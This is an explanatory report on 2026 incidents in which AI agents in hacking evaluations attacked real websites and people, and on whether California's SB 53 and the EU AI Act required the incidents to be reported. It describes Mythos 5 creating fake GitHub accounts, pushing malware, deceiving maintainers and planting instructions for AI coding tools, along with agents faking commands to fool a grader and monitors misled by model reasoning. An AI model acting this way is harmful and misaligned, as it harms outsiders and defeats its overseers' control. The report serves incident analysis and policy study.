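In July, Anthropic suggested that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In the reruns, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, and 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three turns since. A limit set at the start might hold better than one inserted halfway through an attack, but this run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

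Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It had already identified the website as belonging to a real business, so evidence of this made almost no difference. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced its rate of acting against the site from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages and data. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had seldom raised the question of authorisation on its own. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75 percent of answers, but when asked who had granted it, it always answered that nobody had.

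The research model looked worse than it had in July, when Anthropic had treated its decision to stop as a hopeful sign. In reruns that started from the point where it had originally backed off, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It might have stopped later, but Anthropic could not say how likely that was. But when Anthropic offered it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always accepted within four turns of losing its target. A working way to abandon the task would probably have prevented that break-in, and perhaps the one in January.

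Anthropic also used tools that translate the models' internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool's output indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the result as weak support at most. Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone. The evidence for poor reasoning is therefore much stronger than the evidence for dishonesty.

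The other experiments have limits too. Anthropic used AI models to sort most of the answers and could not check them all by hand. An edited transcript may look odd to the model, and when a rerun starts in the middle of an attack, the model may continue it partly because the earlier steps are already in the transcript. Anthropic studied the January incident only briefly. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, including what it means for a model to hold a belief.

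### The replication and a training decision

Six or seven runs are too few to establish a tendency, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the problem. It gave models a capture-the-flag task that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, while an automated auditor ran the simulated world. In 82 percent of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent.

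Those rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with such unclear limits. A more serious problem is that in every harmful run the models correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Such an experiment can show what a model does when it treats its situation as fake, but not how readily it would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

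The comparison between models is more useful, and it weakens Anthropic's tentative suggestion in July that more advanced models respond more appropriately. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, had rates of 21 and 22 percent, lower than the two newest models, and Mythos 5 looks like an outlier.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. A second simulation casts some doubt on this. It used coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried to.

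After deciding that the model was partly at fault, Anthropic examined its training. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately impossible, and one without. It left the exercises out of the second version partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls the omission a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, though it has found no single root cause. Investigators who looked only at the open connection would have had no reason to examine that training decision.

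### What the early classification cost

After the September findings, Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated. It also found that the classifiers on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The error in the July classification was to treat the failure to isolate the tests as a reason to doubt that the models were misaligned.

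Anthropic had good reason to disclose the break-ins quickly, since the victims did not know about them. That reason applies much less to the explanation, because Anthropic could have told the victims and the public everything it knew about the break-ins while leaving the cause open. Most of the facts it gave in July proved accurate, apart from the missing incident and some small corrections, but it revised the explanation after six weeks.

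An early explanation can also persist after it has been corrected. A day after the revision, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the environment had "lied to the model by accident" and the model had believed it. The article called the incidents a supply-chain problem rather than four separate model failures. In a disclosure that Willison (2026) quoted in August, OpenAI likewise wrote that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test after "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment".

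When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With that reasoning hidden, it flagged about half. Anthropic's staff had trusted the reasoning in much the same way in July.

Anthropic's revision counts against self-interest as the reason for the first classification, even though a company that sells a model would rather have a faulty test than a faulty model. Anthropic published findings that damaged its own product and disclosed a training decision that nobody outside had known to ask about. But only Anthropic could have done this. The experiments require the transcripts, the models and access to their internal activity, and Anthropic has released only one transcript, the one from Mythos 5. A victim who doubted the July account could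 have pointed to Opus 4.7's conduct but could not have run any tests.

### Irregular's share

Anthropic also changed how it described the open connection. In July it wrote of a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Axios corrected its story to reflect the misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, instead attributed the connection to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". So by September Anthropic was accepting more of the blame for the model while describing the network fault in terms that pointed to its contractor.

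In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepted that it had unintentionally made internet access available and blamed "human oversight" for giving its fictional company a name that matched a real domain. On November 3 its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Irregular explained in its post who was supposed to check the connection before a test began, which an outsider would need to know to divide the blame between them.

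Irregular mainly discussed the attack on the company with the matching name, and argued that it revealed nothing notable about any particular model. This view has some support, because models from several developers attacked the same domain. When different models make the same error in the same test, the test may well be the cause. But developers train their models in similar ways, so the models may also share a weakness. In addition, Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had identified as real.

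Irregular also maintained that its customers' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Counting by cause makes sense for an engineer with one network to repair, but less sense for the organisations that models broke into, since each suffered its own loss. Irregular gave a rate, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but no total. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had told its customers about the problem in late July and that they disclosed it separately, with Google last. For most of the time between Irregular's notice and Google's disclosure, nobody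 outside could have worked out how many developers the fault had affected.

METR's review could settle some of these disputes. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review relied on Anthropic's report alone and was done under earlier terms that let the company veto publication. As of November 5, 2026, METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the four break-ins.

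## The UK AI Security Institute's test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and Anthropic had thought that Claude was offline. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, some of AISI's agents used that access to attack real people and organisations.

AISI put seven models through a capture-the-flag exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It did 122 runs, with the developers' classifiers switched off. On August 4, it published an account listing 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, from 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference in the number of runs hardly explains the gap between the two models.

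### Thirty-four hours on GitHub

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long attempt by a single agent. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a small network that AISI had built, and the permitted methods failed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent then noticed a machine in the network contacting GitHub, a site where developers share code. It searched GitHub for software that the machine might be downloading and chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent planned a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the target will later install. It got round GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted a change with hidden malicious code to the project.

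The project's maintainers had to approve the change, so Mythos 5 tried to persuade them. A diagram from AISI's technical report, posted by Willison (2026), shows the steps it took. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented names and hid instructions in a bug report for any AI coding tool that might read it. An outside developer tested the change and warned publicly that it contained malware. Mythos 5 denied this. It used a second account to post a favourable review, timed "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", and then thanked that account for its "independent verification".

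XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to put the malicious code back. Nobody approved the change. The sequence lasted about 34 hours. The run ended when the model reached its token limit, a cap on how much text it could process.

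Agents also helped one another across runs. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and giving instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but the agent did briefly gain access to the environment where the code ran. The developer, who was suspicious of the code, had run it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, so "near miss" is a fair description.

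### A serious incident but not an escape

AISI stressed that this was "not a case of a model escaping". It wrote that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and that AISI itself had opened the internet connection. Its description is accurate if escaping means getting past a barrier.

But AISI was using "sandbox" in a narrow sense. Its sandbox separated the agents from the rest of the institute's computers, but not from the public. Willison was most surprised that AISI ran the agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all". It is reassuring for AISI's own network that no agent escaped, but that doesn't show how well the test protected GitHub's users.

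Even AISI's August statement about its own systems may need qualifying. Anthropic later examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reported that in six of them, the model had repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer. If that computer belonged to AISI's infrastructure and not to the simulated network, the statement was too strong.

Press coverage tended to group the case with the escapes. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* put two developers' models under one headline, and The Record added the case to a list of incidents that had raised questions about "the adequacy of containment practices". Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objected to this grouping in Scientific American. The incidents, which by then included one at Meta, had arisen in different ways, and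 Martin saw their common failure as the lack of anyone monitoring the tests.

AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, on the morning of July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The activity had been going on since July 25. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, and it admits that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The lack of monitoring was an operational failure, which people would miss if they argued only about whether a model escaped.

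### How much the settings explain

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and no classifiers. AISI partly agreed, writing that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker), because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Its standing instructions did tell them not to give up if their first approach failed. In some runs, including the worst one, AISI's prompt also mistakenly barred agents from the network they needed for the intended solution. Constantin reported Anthropic's view that this mistake made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules.

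However, the runs with the faulty prompt are also evidence against the model. The mistake explains why the agent ran out of permitted options, but not why it kept going after that. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs with such a prompt. AISI had meant agents to take that route, but the model did not know this and was breaking an explicit rule.

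AISI also found runs in which agents took unsanctioned action even though they had the instructions they needed for the intended solution. Engadget noted that in some of these runs, the agent went straight to the harmful method. AISI's August post does not give the number of these runs, and the worst run was not among them. These runs are good evidence that agents would misbehave even without an impossible task, but they don't show how much an impossible task increases misbehavior.

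Settings that every model shared cannot by themselves explain why nearly all the trouble came from one model. The five other models had the same open connection and took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those runs would have included one. The other models may have been less capable rather than better behaved, since opening accounts and writing working malware take skill. The faulty prompts may also not have been spread evenly among the models.

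Calling the outcome unsurprising also makes AISI more responsible for it, because an operator should foresee predictable behaviour. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, defended the experiment in Scientific American as "good science and reasonable practice", but thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring.

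AISI noted that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into the publicly available Fable 5. Those customers presumably aren't asking the model to attack anything, but they normally use it with one of the permissive settings AISI tested.

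### Telling the model that its target was real

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on October 23. AISI's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise.

Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. Mythos 5's summary called the maintainers "personas", so it included the agent's assumption that they were fictional. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and replaced words like "personas" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the outside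 world, and separately asked the model what it thought of the attack.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in 25 out of 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three out of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise those three replays, but the 22 in which the model stopped support AISI's suspicion that the lack of an explicit ban had contributed. One of the 16 edits had already stated that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, yet Mythos 5 had carried on. An outright prohibition therefore usually stopped the model, even though a statement of scope had not. Testers who list the permitted targets normally expect an agent to leave everything else alone, but that was not a safe assumption with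 Mythos 5.

The replays may overstate how hard the model was to stop. Each one began partway through the attack, with the model's own ranked list of next steps still in the summary, and the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They also note that limits would often come in the system prompt or the user's message, where the model might be more likely to follow them than if they appeared in its notes.

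Five other models also frequently attacked in replays while saying, when asked, that this would harm real people. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details to check.

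Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument for this claim. In the most common one, the model treated a project file containing instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, although many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them.

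All the invalid arguments favoured continuing the attack. This is slightly less damning than it sounds, because the maintainer was real, and invalid arguments for that true conclusion are easier to miss. But Mythos 5 also became more inclined to call the maintainer simulated as an attack went on. In 18 of 25 replays, another Claude model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime suggested the maintainer was real.

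Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", which is similar to the biased reasoning Anthropic had found in its own incidents. "Mistake" is therefore a poor label for the attack, because acting on a learned bias can count as acting knowingly under Shah and colleagues' definitions.

### "A severe form of dishonesty"

Anthropic's description of the incident changed a great deal between August and October. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic emphasized testing, calling for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". At the end of August, it pointed out that the internet access in AISI's test had been deliberate, unlike in Anthropic's own incidents.

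In October, Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", as Constantin reported. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the fake identities more harshly, as "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) still mentions the open connection and the disabled safeguards at the start, but as background. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated the case about as serious as Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI.

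Dishonesty is a different charge from biased reasoning. If Mythos 5 had sincerely and reasonably believed the maintainers were characters in an exercise, deceiving them would have been closer to play-acting. The charge of dishonesty makes sense only if one thinks the model did not really believe this or should not have relied on the belief. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. The October replays don't settle that question either, but they make it less important, because Mythos 5 attacked whether or not it said the maintainer was real.

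When the incident's category changed, AISI (2026) kept its earlier account of the settings and described alignment as "an additional dimension" of the incident. It wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected. So AISI, unlike Anthropic after its July post, could find fault with Mythos 5 without withdrawing its first explanation.

### Better behaviour or better guesses about the test

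Both organisations found that newer Claude models behaved much better. AISI's evidence includes a larger experiment, in which Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back in other runs |
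|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI does not make that claim. Its researchers found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model may behave well only because it suspects such a test, in which case customers could not count on the same behaviour outside testing.

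Anthropic's suggestion deserves some weight because the company knows what it changed in training and AISI does not, although Anthropic also has a commercial interest in selling its newer models. Whichever explanation is right, the improvement is limited. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked an outsider in the fresh challenges, but both frequently continued the July attack when the researchers started them in the middle of it. XenoSpectrum's comparison of the two October analyses likewise reports that models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

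OpenAI's models got worse between versions, with scores rising from zero for GPT-5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so its zero may reflect limited skill more than restraint. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported the rise before the October study, based on tests run before the model's release. The 32 percent is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

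Neither side can easily settle the matter, because a test that no model could recognise would have to look just like the real internet, and after July AISI has good reason not to use the real one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says that it is in a simulation. Models sometimes show signs of this belief outside tests as well. OpenAI reported such signs in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use.

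### AISI as operator and investigator

AISI examines developers' models on the public's behalf, but in this case it had also run the test that went wrong. A week after the alert, it published a summary and a 35-page technical report. The report listed five possible contributing factors, including AISI's decision to disable safeguards, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI told GitHub before publishing, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify affected users. By the time it published, AISI had also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reported.

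AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had made three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, announced that the institute had made all three, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most testing. Anthropic's October assessment notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI had written in August that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

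AISI has been less forthcoming about its own decisions. The August post does not identify who judged open access acceptable or when that judgment was last reviewed, and the October study covers only alignment. AISI also described the behaviour as the kind it "exists to uncover" in "a controlled evaluation". But it had set out to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would deceive strangers, and outsiders who had not agreed to take part stopped the malicious code.

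AISI has conflicting incentives. It ran the test, so it benefits if blame falls on the model. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. That gives it a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. AISI criticised its own settings in August and Anthropic's model in October, so neither incentive seems to have determined its findings. However, AISI and Anthropic shared findings while they worked, so their agreement about Mythos 5 is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate investigations would be.

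AISI has continued to advise developers since the incident. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, set out the practices AISI considers most urgent, though AISI said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Lessons from a failed test could improve that advice, but they also give outsiders a reason to want an account of the failure from someone other than AISI.

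AISI has arranged for METR to review the test. In August they were still working out the scope, and in October AISI was sharing the transcripts and what it called "relevant access". The transcripts will let METR judge what the agents did. To find out why AISI left the connection open with nobody watching, METR would need to question the staff who ran the test. METR's September agreement with Anthropic allows it to question staff there.

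## Which events California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act required companies to report

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published accounts of what their agents had done, and each chose what to include. Two laws could have limited that choice for the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to the state. The EU AI Act places a similar duty on companies that offer such models in Europe. California officials decided that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. In early December 2026, lawyers and officials still disagreed about whether the AI Act did.

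### Four classes of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" involving their models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), even when someone else is running the model. For AISI's test, the duty would therefore have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four classes of incident.

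| Class | What must happen | Harm or risk required |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Materially increased catastrophic risk |

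(Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its outputs.)

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

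Lawmakers narrowed these classes shortly before they passed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists the changes they made "to address opposition concerns", including limiting some classes to incidents that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* attributes the words "death or bodily injury" to the same amendments. Without that condition on loss of control, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in.

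SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. So reportable incidents can involve models that the company has not released.

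The public would not see such a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, although OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 OES must also publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal where members of the public can file reports too, so Hugging Face could have submitted one. But OES is required to review only developers' reports, and a victim would struggle to explain why an incident qualifies without the developer's records.

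Even a report that met the threshold would have brought only limited accountability. The codified reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires OES to review reports but gives it no power to question the company, so the office is not fully a forum in Bovens's sense.

### The break-in, class by class

OpenAI's agents copied private code from Hugging Face, not a frontier model's weights. The first class also requires a death or injury, and nobody has reported one.

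The incident fell far short of the catastrophe class's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, although the agents' conduct fits two of the three behaviours in the definition. They carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and they evaded OpenAI's control.

The loss-of-control category describes the event best, because OpenAI's agents spent days on the internet without the company's knowledge and against its wishes. But the law requires an injury for this category too. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's systems and this had injured a patient, OpenAI would have had to file a report, even though the company and its agents would have acted the same way.

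The deception class is the only one that requires no actual harm, so it is the most natural category for a near miss. It is also the only class where it is debatable whether the incident qualified. The agents got past OpenAI's controls mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not deception in the ordinary sense. But Wijk and colleagues found that some agents faked commands in their own transcripts to fool the grader. OpenAI ran the grader, so this was arguably a deceptive technique aimed at OpenAI. It is less clear that a grader counts as "monitoring", and the known fakes were minor.

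SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception class, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". Press accounts made it sound broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the law expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym's designers wanted to elicit attacks on specified software, not to see whether agents would falsify records to deceive the company testing them. The exception therefore probably does not apply, though OpenAI could argue that any hacking test run without filters encourages a model to get around whatever controls it meets.

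The remaining requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's statements would support an argument that the break-in met it, since the company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of possible loss of control. But the fact that agents broke into a company to pass a benchmark is fairly weak evidence of a risk to more than 50 lives.

The break-in clearly fell outside three of the classes and probably outside the fourth. The first three classes apply regardless of whether an event was an escape, an operational failure or misalignment. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting an injury by choosing a milder label for its cause, but the duty to report also depends heavily on luck.

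### "Did not meet the threshold"

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the state's OES, testified at an August 10 hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He testified more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, and before the finding about faked commands became public, so the committee did not have the evidence most relevant to the deception class.

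OES later defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the state did not intend SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable for ordinary cyberattacks, because an office that received a report of every stolen password could easily overlook a serious case. But a law could require companies to report when their own agents break into someone else's systems without requiring them to report every attack they suffer.

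Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom, defended SB 53 differently, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Under the text that AGORA reproduces, the law's annual review requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to change that on its own initiative.

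The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies had nothing to report, failed to report something, or filed a report.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was strong and that it was a meaningful bill the governor was willing to sign. By September, he was emphasising what California had lost when Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it had several "pathways" to trigger it. Wiener was then running for Congress and had a reason to defend that bill, but some specialists also saw the veto as a loss. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argued that SB 1047's mandatory audits could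 have helped prevent such incidents.

Calvin's argument is about prevention, and a reporting duty can help with that only after something has gone wrong. An early version of SB 53 also required independent audits, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that they would not have begun until 2030, so restoring that requirement would not have helped Hugging Face.

### The attorney general's investigation

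California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate the break-in even if it did not qualify as a critical safety incident. His office had opened a formal investigation by early September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16.

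The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public by saying it tested them under strict control. Neither allegation requires the state to show that anyone was injured or that the damage reached $1 billion.

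The state also disclosed that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published accounts of only a few such cases. In July, KQED had written that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models under development had gone rogue without the company mentioning it. The attorney general's questions produced at least a rough count for OpenAI. That count is hard to interpret because the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, so the incidents could range from trivial lapses to serious break-ins.

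According to the state, OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about all of these cases. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quoted the state's complaint that the company had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and shared information.

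The two sides also classify the incidents differently. Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI and called the break-in "the predictable result of an internal culture" at OpenAI. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Pusateri called the incidents "misalignment" and said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". At Anthropic, the word "misalignment" had led to an examination of one company's training decisions, but Pusateri's use of it made the problem look industry-wide. The word does not settle who is responsible, since a particular developer can still have carelessly handled a problem that every developer shares.

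### Proposed changes in California and New York's law

In August, OpenAI urged California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing in October. On December 7, senators introduced bills that would temporarily ban work on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, set safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*). None of these steps changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

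The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own bill, the RAISE Act, when California enacted SB 53. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days, though the shorter deadline matters only for events that meet the reporting threshold. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also defined reportable incidents more broadly. It included cases in which a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have suited near misses far better than an injury requirement does. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, and it does not take effect until January 2027.

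### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act sets a lower bar for harm. Under the Act, an AI system's malfunction or other incident is serious if it causes one of these results, even indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

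Serious damage to a single company's property could therefore meet the EU definition. But the harm must have happened, so the definition excludes near misses, as most of California's definition does.

For general-purpose models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the duty to report comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. These providers must assess and reduce their models' risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 55 does not set a deadline in days.

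The specific deadlines come from a code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily and can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the two most relevant to the 2026 incidents: five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code. Missing one of the code's deadlines would not automatically break the law, but it would make it harder for a company to argue that it reported without undue delay.

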